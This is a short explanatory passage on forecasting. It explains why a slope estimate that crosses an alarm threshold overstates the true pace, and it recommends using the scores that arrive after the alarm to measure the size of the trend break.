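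A forecaster shouldn't use the estimate that triggered the alarm as the new pace. In this scheme, a separate series raises an alarm only if its estimated slope exceeds roughly 25 points a year. If the true pace has risen to 20, every estimate that triggers an alarm is at least about 5 points too high. Scores that arrive after the alarm don't have this bias, so the forecaster should use them to estimate the size of the break, and return to the old trend if those scores fall back to it.
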